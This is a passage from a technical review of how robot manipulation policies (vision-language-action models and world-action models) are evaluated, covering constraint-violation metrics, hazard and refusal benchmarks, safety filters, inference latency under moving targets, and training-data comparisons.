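$$\text{safe success} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}[\text{success}_i]\,(1 - V_i)$$

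where $V_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ contains a violation and 0 otherwise.

Suppose system A puts the pot on the stove in 90 of 100 episodes but breaks something in 15 of those, while system B succeeds in 80 of 100 and breaks something in 3 of those. A has the higher success rate, but B has more safe successes, 77 against 75, although a difference of two episodes could easily be due to chance. Counting safe successes also leaves out violations in failed episodes. If B broke something in all 20 of its failed episodes and A broke nothing in its 10, B's violation rate would be 23% and A's 15%.

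Cumulative cost depends heavily on how one counts violations. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how long violations last on LIBERO tasks. When a robot exceeded the force limit, it typically did so for one control step, a twentieth of a second. When it pushed a nearby object out of place, the object typically stayed there for 42 steps. If each step in violation counts as one point, nudging a salt shaker would add 42 times as much to the total as slamming the pot into a shelf.

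Their severity score avoids this by using only the worst moment. For a quantity with an upper limit, such as force,

$$d = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0,\ x_{\max} - \tau)}{s - \tau}\right)$$

where $x_{\max}$ is the highest value in the episode, $\tau$ is the limit and $s$ is a value that clearly counts as severe. With a limit of 200 newtons and a severe value of 400, a contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005, one of 300 scores 0.5 and one of 500 scores 1. An episode's score is the highest across all its constraints. A score of 0.5 for force and 0.5 for a tilted cup needn't mean equal harm, though, because each constraint has its own scale.

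A robot that never moves has a violation rate, cost and severity of zero. Its safe success is also zero, which is one reason to report safe success alongside the other metrics. Fan and colleagues checked whether inaction made their policies look safe by counting the violation-free failures in which the robot never touched anything. For every policy and group of tasks, these were at most 7.2% of violation-free failures, and usually there were none.

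Even for a robot that does move, a clean record can mean less than it seems to. If the true violation rate is $p$ and episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Zero violations in 300 trials only show that the violation rate is probably below about 1%. At a 1% rate, a robot that does 100 jobs a day would cause about one violation a day. Showing that the rate is probably below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a violation, and the result applies only to conditions like those in the test.

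### WAMs and VLAs on ordinary tasks

No study appears to have compared a world-model planner with a VLA on constraint violations. The closest evidence comes from *SafeVLA-Bench*, which includes two WAMs. It leaves existing tasks unchanged and checks each recorded episode against up to eight limits, on contact forces, displaced objects, tilted or slipping loads, joint torque and collisions of the arm with itself. A limit doesn't apply when the task requires breaking it, such as tilting a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

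The table shows nine of the 27 results. Each LIBERO score is an average over four suites of 200 episodes each. RoboCasa-365 is a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks, with 900 episodes per policy. Safe success here is the success rate minus the share of episodes that succeeded with a violation.

| System | Kind | Benchmark | Success (%) | No violation (%) | Safe success (%) | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
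| VLA-Adapter | VLA | LIBERO | 97.6 | 82.0 | 80.6 | 0.104 |
| UniVLA | VLA | LIBERO | 94.8 | 79.5 | 77.7 | 0.127 |
| π0.5 | VLA | LIBERO | 96.6 | 77.6 | 75.2 | 0.147 |
| Cosmos Policy | WAM | LIBERO | 95.2 | 77.1 | 73.7 | 0.147 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | VLA | LIBERO | 94.2 | 72.0 | 70.2 | 0.169 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | VLA | RoboCasa-365 | 81.9 | 50.1 | 44.2 | 0.233 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | VLA | RoboCasa-365 | 53.6 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 0.253 |
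| GigaWorld-Policy | WAM | RoboCasa-365 | 43.1 | 52.0 | 23.1 | 0.255 |
| π0.5 | VLA | RoboCasa-365 | 42.3 | 51.2 | 22.5 | 0.195 |

Both WAMs violate constraints about as often as π0.5. On LIBERO, Cosmos Policy's violations are also as severe as π0.5's, while on RoboCasa-365, GigaWorld-Policy's are more severe. The RoboCasa-365 comparison is less controlled because the two policies started from different random scenes.

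*Beyond Task Success* found earlier that WAMs often disturbed distractor objects less than VLAs did. Cosmos Policy doesn't fit that pattern here. Averaged over the four LIBERO suites, it pushed a nearby object more than 5 mm out of place in 13% of episodes, the second-highest rate of the 18 policies.

The reversal in the worked example also occurs in practice. On LIBERO, π0.5 succeeds more often than UniVLA, but UniVLA's safe success rate is 2.5 points higher. On RoboCasa-365, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeds almost twice as often as GigaWorld-Policy with about the same violation rate. It therefore has far fewer unsafe episodes per 100 completed tasks, about 61 compared with 111 for GigaWorld-Policy.

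Across the study, 58% of failed episodes contained a violation, compared with 22% of successful ones. But among policies tested on the same suite, a higher success rate only weakly predicted a lower violation rate, perhaps because most of these policies learned to reproduce demonstrated actions and their training did not penalise violations on the way to the goal.

Training a policy to avoid violations can reduce them without lowering success much. Fan and colleagues paired safe and unsafe successful π0.5 episodes from LIBERO-Spatial and trained the policy to prefer the safe one in each pair. Over three training runs, the average share of violation-free episodes rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

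### Force limits and ISO 10218

The 200-newton limit comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work close to people. According to The Robot Report, the revised ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, now incorporates that specification. IBF Solutions says ISO 10218-2:2025 sets separate limits for force, which matters most for broad contact, and pressure, which matters most for sharp edges. The standard also distinguishes contact that pushes a body part aside from contact that clamps it so the person can't pull away.

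*SafeVLA-Bench* uses a number from the older specification but doesn't test whether a robot meets the current standard. Its scenes contain no people, and it applies the limit to contact with furniture and other objects. The 400-newton value for severe contact also comes from a rule about human contact, which allows about twice as much force for a brief push as for clamping. Fan and colleagues describe their limits as simulator stand-ins, not certification thresholds. None of the other benchmarks in this section appears to test against the contact limits of ISO 10218 either.

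The number of violations depends heavily on the force limit. With a limit of 100 newtons, the average share of violation-free episodes on LIBERO falls from 78% to 61%, and with 500 newtons it rises to 87%. The higher limit also changes which policy has the lowest violation rate in all five groups of tasks. If a force must last for two control steps to count, 64% of the force violations on LIBERO disappear. Some of those brief peaks may be artefacts of how the simulator calculates contact.

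Some tasks may also be impossible within the limits. In the RoboCasa-365 task of moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful episode from all nine policies contained a violation. Either the task requires firm contact or all nine policies do it badly, and the scores don't show which.

### Benchmarks with hazards built in

Other benchmarks add hazards to the scene. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes 66 scenarios built in RoboTwin, with dangers such as heated cookware, fragile objects and narrow gaps. It sorts episodes into four outcomes, which separate harmless failures from dangerous ones.

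| Policy | Safe success (%) | Unsafe success (%) | Safe failure (%) | Unsafe failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 42 | 6 | 37 | 15 |
| RDT | 30 | 10 | 34 | 26 |
| Diffusion Policy | 24 | 10 | 34 | 32 |
| ACT | 20 | 12 | 31 | 37 |

Here the more capable policies are also safer, and ranking them by safe success gives the same order as ranking them by success. A less capable policy that misses the pot may well hit something else. The pattern is clearer than in *SafeVLA-Bench*, but it comes from four policies, none of them a WAM.

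Lyu and colleagues also measure how long the robot stays too close to a hazard, even without touching it. In one episode, the robot lifted a pot but spent about 62% of the time violating a limit or inside the warning margin around one. A violation count would include only the moment when the robot crossed a spatial boundary.

*VLA-Arena* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a 170-task benchmark with safety as one of its four areas. Its software lists five safety suites with 15 tasks each, covering static obstacles, moving obstacles, careful grasping, hazardous areas and keeping objects in their original state. Developers fine-tune on the easiest of three difficulty levels and test on all three. The leaderboard gives cumulative cost and success separately for the safety tasks. The researchers conclude that current VLAs take little account of safety constraints.

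Later papers that use a benchmark don't always report constraint violations alongside success rates. *LoopVLA* (2026) evaluates on the easiest level of *VLA-Arena* and reports the average success rate across all suites, including the safety ones. A robot that reaches the goal by hitting an obstacle could raise that average.

In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 19,664 collision-free demonstrations and used them to fine-tune eight VLAs of different kinds. They class two of these, UniVLA and VLA-JEPA, as based on world models. The physical tests include avoiding clutter and moving around a human hand holding an object. More varied training data made the robots' movements safer, but they still often failed to complete the tasks. Neither UniVLA nor VLA-JEPA searches over predicted outcomes before acting, so the results provide little evidence about planners.

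### When the instruction is the hazard

A robot can stay within every force limit and still do something dangerous, such as handing a knife to a baby. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with pairs of scenes that need almost the same movement, such as putting a power bank on a tray and putting it on a stovetop. A robot that can do the safe task but doesn't attempt the dangerous one has probably recognised the danger, but if it can do neither, its failure on the dangerous task isn't evidence of caution.

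The benchmark has 51 dangerous tasks, covering fire, electricity, chemicals, food, privacy, property and personal injury. The main experiment fine-tuned four vision-language-action models (VLAs) on safe demonstrations only and tested them on ten pairs of safe and dangerous tasks. As the policies got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. By the end of training, π0 succeeded on 36% of safe tasks and 33% of dangerous ones.

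A robot given dangerous instructions can often come close to causing harm even if its success rate is low. Chen and colleagues therefore also record when it reaches a point at which harm is imminent, even if it then drops the object. π0 reached this point in 61% of dangerous episodes, almost twice as often as it completed the action. When instructed to put an object into an electrical outlet, the VLA NORA succeeded slightly less often than VLA-Adapter (34% versus 36%) but reached the point of imminent harm much more often (62% versus 46%).

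Adding demonstrations of refusal, in which the arm starts towards the workspace and then returns to a safe position, helped greatly. When trained on equal numbers of refusal and safe demonstrations, π0 still succeeded on 36% of safe tasks, while its success on dangerous tasks fell to 4%. Most of the remaining failures involved pairs of tasks that look or sound alike, such as handing a baby a safe or a dangerous object.

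The results were similar on a real Franka arm, with harmless substitutes for the dangerous objects and a mannequin for the baby. Across five kinds of task, with 100 trials per instruction, refusal training reduced dangerous completions from 39.6% to 0.4% and left success on safe tasks about the same. The robot gave the mannequin the dangerous object in 82 of 100 trials before this training and in none afterwards. By the bound above, the true rate for that task could still be as high as 3%.

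Greater skill affects physical and semantic violations differently. A more skilful arm may bump into fewer things, but it is also better at carrying out a harmful instruction. Averaging both kinds of violation into one safety score could hide both effects.

### Rejecting an action before the robot moves

The main safety argument for world models is that a planner can reject a dangerous action, such as one that would sweep a glass off the counter, before the robot executes it. A plain VLA has no predicted outcome to inspect. Tests of World Action Planner give the argument some support, since prediction helped the robot stop driving a can into a basket's rim, but the study measured success, not collisions.

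A world model can also help train a VLA to avoid collisions. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses one to predict progress and collision risk while the policy trains in imagined scenes, so the policy can learn without causing collisions on a real robot. This is different from checking each action at run time.

The outcome a world model imagines may be wrong. Some world models depict failed grasps as successes, and a planner that searches many candidates may pick one because the model missed a collision. Force is a particular problem because a gentle touch and a hard blow can look alike on video. The typical force violation on LIBERO lasts a twentieth of a second, so a model that predicts only the scene at the end of a two-second chunk would miss it unless something visibly moved.

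VLAs can also have their actions checked, by adding a safety filter between the policy and the motors. A common design uses a control barrier function, $h(x)$, which is positive when the arm is clear of an obstacle and zero at the edge of the safe region. The filter makes the smallest change to the policy's command $u_\pi$ that satisfies

$$\dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which the clearance changes under command $u$, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The arm may approach the obstacle quickly from far away, must slow down as it gets closer, and can't cross the edge. This works only if the filter knows where the obstacle is and the motors follow the command.

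*VLSA* (2025) introduced such a filter, AEGIS, along with SafeLIBERO, a benchmark that adds obstacles to LIBERO tasks. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) says the easier level has an obstacle near the target object and the harder level has one in the arm's path. SafeLIBERO measures the share of episodes without a collision, the success rate and the time taken. *VLSA* reports that AEGIS improved obstacle avoidance by 59.16% and success by 17.25%. Safety and success can improve together on this benchmark, probably because hitting an obstacle often makes the task fail.

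The source of the filter's information matters as much as its design. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance* compares its own filter with AEGIS and plain π0.5, using obstacle positions from the simulator. This setup isolates how well the filter changes the movement, but a robot in a kitchen would have to find the obstacles with its cameras.

A filter for semantic dangers needs to interpret the scene. Chen and colleagues used a vision-language model to check the instruction and camera image for dangers at the start of a task and about every 20 steps after that. The arm stopped if the model detected one. The best-studied version caught 77% of hazards on average and wrongly flagged 10% of safe cases. It caught every electrical and fire hazard but no property hazards, such as throwing away valuables. A smaller model, given only the image, flagged every case as dangerous, so it would stop the arm even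 on safe tasks.

False alarms add up when a filter checks many actions. If it wrongly rejects 5% of safe action chunks and an episode has 20 chunks, it will interrupt about 64% of harmless episodes, assuming the errors are independent. A benchmark should therefore report how often the filter intervenes, how often it is wrong and what the robot does after each intervention.

A filter is part of the pipeline, so comparing a filtered planner with an unfiltered VLA doesn't isolate the benefit of planning. A better experiment would test both systems with and without the same filter, using the same obstacle information. If the filter removes the difference in collisions, the planner's predictions may not be needed to avoid them. The predictions might still help with consequences that a distance check can't predict, such as a pot tipping over after the arm releases it.

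## Latency and the cost of running the system

Searching over possible futures and checking actions for collisions both take computing time. During that time, a real arm must either wait or continue with an old plan, and an object such as a pot may slide. The most common benchmarks don't account for this delay. *RAVEL* (2026) explains that LIBERO and RoboTwin 2.0 pause the simulated world during every model call. A system that computes for five seconds therefore gets the same score as one that reaches the same decision in 50 milliseconds.

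### Latency, control rate and reaction time

Latency per call, $\tau$, is the time from giving the model an observation to receiving a chunk of actions. Dividing it by $n$, the number of actions the robot executes before the next call, gives the latency per action, $\tau/n$. The control rate, $f$, is the number of actions the robot executes per second. Latency per action measures the computing time each action requires, but it is a poor measure of how quickly the robot responds. If a call takes 400 ms and the robot executes 20 actions before the next one, the latency per action is only 20 ms. But at a control rate of ten actions per second, a robot that waits during each call takes a new image only every 2.4 seconds.

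Researchers also start and stop timing at different points. *TurboVLA* (2026) measures from when the images are already in GPU memory to when the action chunk is ready there, which leaves out preparing the images and sending the actions to the robot. *LIBERO-Dynamic* (Ren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes both steps. Some systems release their first action before the rest of the chunk is ready, so *RAVEL* also reports first-action latency.

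Most papers report mean or median latency, and both can hide slow calls. The 95th percentile is the latency that only one call in twenty exceeds, so an episode with 100 calls will have about five slower ones, any of which may come just as the gripper closes.

To find the worst-case reaction time, suppose the pot slips just after the camera has taken an image. The model spends $\tau$ computing a chunk for a pot that has already moved, and the robot spends $n/f$ executing it. Only then does a new image show the slip, and the model needs another $\tau$ to respond:

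$$R_{\max} = 2\tau + \frac{n}{f}$$

If the slip comes at a random moment, the average is $1.5\tau + n/(2f)$. A real robot adds delays in its cameras and motors.

The length of each action chunk often matters more than the speed of the model. In *React When You Need To* (2026), a robot failed to react to a moving obstacle when it finished each chunk before calling the model again. Versions with long gaps between calls also failed, while those that made frequent calls to the model did well.

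### Timings on one device

Zhang and colleagues timed six models on one device, which they don't name. LingBot-VA appears twice because it has one setting for real robots and another for RoboTwin. The last three columns are calculated from the first two, assuming the robot executes 20 actions a second and finishes each chunk before the next call.

| System | Actions per chunk | Latency per call (ms) | Latency per action (ms) | Movement per chunk (s) | Worst-case reaction (s) |
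|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 50 | 63 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| X-VLA | 30 | 195 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| GE-Act | 36 | 300 | 8.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Cosmos Policy | 16 | 390 | 24.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| LingBot-VA, real robot | 32 | 480 | 15.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Motus | 16 | 1,175 | 73.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| LingBot-VA, RoboTwin | 32 | 5,230 | 163.4 | 1.6 | 12.1 |

π0.5 has by far the fastest call, but if it executes all 50 actions, it can take 2.6 seconds to react, a full second longer than Cosmos Policy. Its speed helps only if the robot calls it more often. With a new call every five actions, π0.5 reacts within 0.4 seconds and spends 63 ms computing for every 250 ms of movement. Cosmos Policy would react within about a second on the same schedule, but the arm would stand still for more than half the time.

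In its RoboTwin setting, LingBot-VA computes for 5.2 seconds to produce 1.6 seconds of movement. It used this setting to score 74.2% on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, the highest total in the robustness comparison, but the simulator paused while the model computed. Zhang and colleagues don't give a robustness score for the faster setting, so it's unclear how much of its lead LingBot-VA would keep on a robot that had to respond promptly.

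The two settings differ in the number of denoising steps, the passes in which a model refines random noise into a video or an action chunk. LingBot-VA uses three steps for the predicted scene and five for the actions on real robots, and 25 and 50 on RoboTwin. Cutting steps speeds up some models more than others. In *Same Path, Less Time* (2026), going from ten steps to one reduced the delay of SmolVLA, a small VLA, from five control steps to one, but reduced π0.5's delay only from three to two.

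The reaction times above are rough, partly because the study's appendix lists different chunk sizes for four of the six models. For LingBot-VA, it lists four actions per chunk instead of 32. If four is correct, the slow setting would need 5.2 seconds of computation for every 0.2 seconds of movement.

The WAMs in this table are slower than π0.5, but a VLA that writes out its reasoning before acting can be even slower. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (*VisualThink-VLA*, 2026) measured 8.4 seconds per step for one such model, ECoT, and 0.37 seconds for their own model, which uses compact visual cues instead of text.

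### A disagreement over Cosmos Policy

Wang and colleagues measured latency and memory for the six systems in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*.

| System | Kind | Latency per call (ms) | Peak GPU memory (GB) | Parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.7 | VLA | 19.1 | 7.6 | 3.4 |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | VLA | 19.8 | 17.9 | 8.9 |
| Cosmos Policy | WAM | 21.3 | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | VLA | 25.4 | 10.1 | 4.7 |
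| Fast-WAM | WAM | 45.3 | 26.3 | 12.4 |
| π0.5 | VLA | 58.8 | 14.2 | 3.6 |

Here π0.5 is the slowest system, and Cosmos Policy is almost three times as fast. In the previous table, Cosmos Policy took six times as long as π0.5. The two studies report similar latencies for π0.5 (59 and 63 ms), but their latencies for Cosmos Policy differ by a factor of 18 (21 and 390 ms).

The 21 ms may be an average over the chunk, since 390 ms divided by 16 actions is about 24 ms. Wang and colleagues state that their figures are per call, not averaged over the chunk, but the template for their run records asks for "latency per action step". Both numbers would make sense if someone followed the template for Cosmos Policy and the stated definition for π0.5.

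Differences in hardware and software could also contribute, since Wang and colleagues did not run every model on the same hardware. Published latencies for Fast-WAM are 45 ms in their study, 63 ms in Ren and colleagues' study and 190 ms in Yuan and colleagues' own. Ren and colleagues also timed π0.5 in two software frameworks on the same type of GPU, and it took 60 ms in JAX and 147 ms in PyTorch. These differences are large but well short of 18-fold, and both studies list five denoising steps for Cosmos Policy. Averaging over the chunk therefore seems the most likely explanation, but confirming it would require the original logs. Wang and colleagues mark the Cosmos Policy entry as pending verification and advise against ranking the systems by latency.

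Memory use limits the choice of GPU. Fast-WAM needs 26.3 GB, too much for a 24 GB consumer card such as the RTX 4090, but Cosmos Policy, the other WAM, needs less memory than four of the other five systems. *TurboVLA*, designed for speed, needs less than 1 GB and makes 32 calls a second on an RTX 4090.

### Computing while the arm moves

Under asynchronous execution, the computer works on the next chunk of actions while the arm executes the current one. *ABPolicy* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, with inference and control running in parallel threads. The arm doesn't have to pause as long as its remaining actions last until inference finishes. When the new chunk arrives, the robot typically skips the actions whose time has already passed.

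Removing the pauses doesn't by itself give the robot newer information. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALagBench*, calculate staleness, the average age of the image behind each action at the moment the robot executes it. Let $d$ be the latency in control steps. If the robot waits during each call, staleness is

$$\frac{n-1}{2} + d$$

control steps. It is exactly the same if the robot keeps moving but the computer starts each call as late as possible. If the computer instead starts a new call as soon as the last one ends, staleness becomes $(3d-1)/2$. With a 50 ms call, 20 actions a second and five actions per chunk, the average age of the image falls from 150 ms to 50 ms. The worst-case reaction time falls to about $2\tau$. The price is a computer that never stops computing.

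Switching chunks in mid-movement creates another problem. Suppose the current chunk takes the gripper around the left of the pot, and an equally good new chunk takes it around the right. Switching halfway could drive the gripper into the pot. Real-time chunking, which Black, Galliker and Levine introduced in 2025, avoids this by fixing the actions that the robot will execute while the model computes the new chunk. The model then fills in the rest of the chunk to continue smoothly from those actions, much as an image generator fills in the missing part of a picture.

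*Mind the Gap* (2026) tested this kind of filling-in on a robot that sorted objects from a conveyor belt. With a 400 ms delay, the robot succeeded in 45 of 50 trials using filling-in and 40 of 50 using plain asynchronous execution. The five-trial difference could be chance, but the motion was also clearly smoother, with about 30% less jerk.

Real-time chunking needs extra computation, however. Ren and colleagues found that it raised the latency of π0.5 from 147 to 170 ms. On their moving-object benchmark, real-time chunking had a best success rate of 37.8%, compared with 43.1% for a method that makes the robot wait and 48.4% for a simpler asynchronous method that blends the old and new chunks. The three methods also handle the queue of actions differently, so the extra 23 ms may not be the reason for the lower success rate.

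### When the world keeps moving

Both *VLALagBench* and *LIBERO-Dynamic* keep simulated time running while the model computes. Wen and colleagues took four LIBERO tasks, moved the target along a closed loop and added a chosen delay of up to 250 ms to every model call. They ran 200 episodes per condition with each of three VLAs: π0.5, GR00T-N1.7 and MolmoAct2.

A 100 ms delay cut π0.5's success rate from 71.5% to 40.5% when it had to set a bowl on a plate moving at 10 cm a second, but only from 86.5% to 74.0% when it had to pick up a bowl moving at the same speed. Setting the bowl down requires more precision because it must land within 3 cm of the plate's centre. On nearly still targets, even a 200 ms delay made only a few points' difference, so ordinary LIBERO scores would hardly change if the simulator kept running during inference.

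Delay acts much like a faster target, and Wen and colleagues turned this into a formula. If $S_0(v)$ is the success rate at target speed $v$ with no delay, then the success rate with a delay is roughly $S_0(\lambda v)$, where

$$\lambda = 1 + a\,\frac{s - s_0}{s_0} + b\,\frac{I}{n}$$

Here $s$ is the staleness with the delay, $s_0$ is the staleness without it, and $I$ is the number of control steps the robot spends waiting per chunk. On a given task, $a$ measures how sensitive the policy is to old images, and $b$ measures how sensitive it is to pauses. For π0.5 setting down the bowl, $a$ is 0.33 and $b$ is 0.32. With five actions per call and a 200 ms delay, staleness rises from two steps to six and the robot waits for four steps, so $\lambda$ is about 1.9. With this delay, a plate moving at 10 cm a second is as hard to hit as one moving at 19 cm a second without it.

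For opening a moving drawer, $a$ is close to zero and $b$ is 1.41. A delay that roughly doubles the effective speed if the robot waits has almost no effect if it keeps moving. The formula predicted π0.5's success rates at delays not used to fit it with a typical error of 5.7 points. It worked less well for GR00T-N1.7, which often failed when the target merely started in an unfamiliar place.

More frequent calls can more than offset a delay. With the plate moving at 12.5 cm a second, π0.5 succeeded 70.0% of the time with continuous calls and a 50 ms delay, compared with 51.5% when calls were instant but came only every five actions.

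The ranking of the three VLAs depends on the task and the speed of the target. When the robot waited during a 200 ms delay, π0.5 was best at dropping a package into a nearly still basket and at setting a bowl on a nearly still plate. At higher speeds, MolmoAct2 was best with the basket and GR00T-N1.7 with the plate. With the basket moving at 10 cm/s, letting the robot move during the model call raised success from 48.5% to 81.5% for π0.5 and from 57% to 92% for MolmoAct2, but only from 30% to 32% for GR00T-N1.7.

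Ren and colleagues tested more kinds of system. They made objects in all 40 LIBERO tasks move at 3, 6 or 9 cm per second and set each system's delay to its median latency on an RTX 5090. Each system ran asynchronously for 1,800 episodes.

| System | Kind | Latency (ms) | Still objects (%) | Moving objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | VLA | 60 | 96.9 | 57.8 |
| Fast-WAM-Joint | WAM | 64 | 98.5 | 40.6 |
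| VLA-JEPA | VLA | 56 | 97.2 | 35.7 |
| Fast-WAM | WAM | 63 | 97.6 | 32.1 |
| π0 | VLA | 57 | 94.2 | 31.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | VLA | 93 | 97.1 | 27.3 |

π0.5 moves from fifth place to first, and Fast-WAM from second to fourth. Differences in latency can't explain this, because the simulator rounds each delay up to a whole number of 50 ms control steps, and all six systems ended up with the same 100 ms. Removing the delay didn't help much either. With eight actions per call, π0.5 scored 59.3% with instant calls and 55.9% with the delay, though the first robot waited for each chunk to finish and the second did not. Most of the drop from 96.9% evidently comes from the motion itself, which none of the policies had met in training.

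The PyTorch version of π0.5 is slower than the JAX version and scored 9 points lower on moving objects. The two versions seem to differ in more than speed, because the PyTorch version scored only 50.4% even with instant calls.

Calling the model too often can make the robot run out of actions. The PyTorch version never succeeded when the robot accepted only one action per call, because the robot ran out long before the next chunk arrived. Success peaked at 48.4% with six actions per call, the shortest interval tested at which the robot never ran out, then fell to 39.3% with 16. Ren and colleagues chose the best interval for each system using the same test episodes they scored, so all the scores for moving objects are slightly inflated.

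Training on moving objects helped more than removing the delay. Training on a mixture of demonstrations with moving and still objects raised π0.5 to 69.3%. A version of Fast-WAM-Joint that received five recent images instead of one rose from 45.4% to 67.1% after training on moving objects alone. A single image can't show how fast an object is moving, so the extra images probably helped. But the training demonstrations used the same tasks, paths and speeds as the test, so these gains may not carry over to unfamiliar motion.

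π0.5 and this WAM were fairly evenly matched on a real Franka arm after training on real moving objects. With four actions per call and ordinary asynchronous execution, π0.5 completed 30 of 50 handovers from a conveyor belt and the WAM completed 23. When chasing a toy car, the WAM completed two more trials out of 50 than π0.5 on each of the car's two paths.

Neither benchmark includes slow systems, for which tests with moving objects would matter most. An object moving at 9 cm per second travels 3.5 cm while Cosmos Policy computes for 390 ms, and 47 cm while LingBot-VA computes for 5.2 seconds in its RoboTwin setting. The benchmarks also omit world-model planners, whose searches can take seconds or minutes.

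### Whether the robot needs the imagined future

In Yuan and colleagues' RoboTwin tests, described earlier, Fast-WAM did as well without generating future video as the variants that generate it. On an RTX 5090D, it takes 190 ms per call, compared with 810 ms for the variant that generates the video first and then the actions. On LIBERO, Fast-WAM averaged 97.6%, compared with 98.0% and 98.5% for the two variants that generate future video and 93.5% for a variant trained without video prediction. All of these tests used simulators that pause while the model computes, so the extra 620 ms did not lower the slower variant's scores.

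In tests with real towels, the Fast-WAM variant that generates video before acting had the highest success rate in the family, but Fast-WAM itself finished faster. Removing video prediction from training reduced the success rate to 10%.

On RoboTwin tasks in tidy scenes, Fast-WAM pressed a stapler in 90% of trials, compared with 52% and 50% for the two variants that generate the future. It hung up a mug in 58%, compared with 71% and 66%. With 100 trials per task, the stapler gap is far too large to be chance. Generating the future seems to help with some movements and interfere with others.

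Run-time prediction also appears to matter more away from the training conditions. On the unfamiliar simulated tasks that Kapoor and colleagues used, a WAM that generates the future first did far better than Fast-WAM. In Ren and colleagues' moving-object test, Fast-WAM-Joint, which generates the future together with the actions, beat Fast-WAM by 8.5 points. The two had almost the same latency, perhaps because the joint version ran with very few denoising steps, as it did on the real arm, where it used one. This comparison is less controlled than Yuan and colleagues' own, since the two checkpoints may have had different amounts of training. A WAM can therefore probably skip generating video on familiar tasks, but it is too early to assume the same for unfamiliar ones.

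### A protocol for timed comparisons

Each row of a results table should describe one configuration: the checkpoint, the number of denoising steps, the number of actions executed per call, whether the robot waits during inference, and the software and numerical precision. LingBot-VA would then have two rows, so readers wouldn't mistakenly pair the success rate of one setting with the latency of the other.

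The row should also name the GPU and how it connects to the robot. Wen and colleagues simulated π0.5 setting a bowl on a plate that moved at 7.5 cm a second, using the delays of four set-ups. It succeeded 84.5% of the time with the delay of an onboard computer and 95% with the delay of a nearby RTX 4090. With the delay of a more powerful GPU, an H100, in a distant data centre, it succeeded 41.5% of the time, because the network added about 200 ms.

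During each call, the simulator should advance by the measured latency. Control steps of 50 ms are too coarse because they round both 56 ms and 93 ms up to 100 ms. Ren and colleagues also use each system's median latency for every call, so an occasional slow call never makes a system fail an episode. Drawing each delay at random from the recorded latencies would fix that. Waiting time should also count towards the time limit. Wen and colleagues extend the limit to make up for pauses, which isolates the effect of delay on skill, but the results then don't show how long the task takes.

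Researchers should run each system at several settings and plot success against computation, for example GPU seconds per second of movement. Higher success often requires more calls. In Ren and colleagues' test of the PyTorch π0.5, asynchronous execution raised success from 43.1% to 48.4%, but successes per thousand calls fell from 9.9 to 3.6. The same plot could include a planner's search budgets and LingBot-VA's two settings, which would show how much the extra 4.75 seconds per call improves success.

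## Separating the method from its data and training compute

In the robustness study by Zhang and colleagues, π0.5 scored 3.5 points higher than Cosmos Policy on LIBERO-Plus. π0.5 was trained on data from several kinds of robots, as well as captions and questions from the web. Cosmos Policy was a video generator trained directly on demonstrations of its tasks. The gap could come from the designs, the data or the amount of training, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell how much each contributed.

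### What each system learned from

Zhang and colleagues list the data that developers used at each stage of training. The table below shows seven of their systems.

| System | Kind | General policy training | Task-specific training |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | VLA | 400 hours of mobile manipulation, tabletop recordings, data from other robots, web data | 1–20 hours |
| OpenVLA-OFT | VLA | 970,000 recordings from various robots | 20–300 trajectories |
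| X-VLA | VLA | 288,000 recordings from various robots | 50 trajectories |
| Motus | Hybrid | 231,000 first-person human videos, 781,000 robot recordings | 100 trajectories |
| LingBot-VA | WAM | 16,000 hours from various robots | 50 trajectories |
| GE-Act | WAM | 3,000 hours from one kind of robot | 1 hour |
| Cosmos Policy | WAM | None | 185 trajectories |

The rows are hard to compare because some are in hours and others in recordings. They also don't always describe the data behind a particular benchmark score. LIBERO supplies 50 demonstrations for each of its 40 tasks, 2,000 in all, so the 185 trajectories are evidently not the training data behind Cosmos Policy's 82.2% on LIBERO-Plus.

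Zhang and colleagues conclude that WAMs have a simpler training process and rely less on varied robot data. That is true of Cosmos Policy but not of LingBot-VA, and it doesn't account for the data used to pretrain the backbones. Cosmos Policy started from Cosmos-Predict2, which had been trained on internet-scale video of natural scenes, hand movements and driving. The table lists web data for π0.5 because its developers added some while training the policy, but omits Cosmos Policy's web data because it was used to pretrain the backbone.

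Counting only robot data therefore understates the training data of any system whose backbone was pretrained on a lot of video. It similarly leaves out the captioned images used to train the backbones of VLAs. A laboratory that can download the backbone for free doesn't have to collect that data or train on it, so Cosmos Policy is an inexpensive way to get a robust robot. But Cosmos Policy's row doesn't show that a WAM learns from less data than a VLA.

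### Familiar to one system, new to another

Training data also determines whether a test is out-of-distribution. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) retrained the VLA ABot-M0 with several backbones. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, it scored 85.9% in RoboTwin's tidy scenes and 85.1% in the randomised ones. A version trained on LIBERO scored 96.8% on that benchmark but 80.0% on LIBERO-Plus, for which it had no further training.

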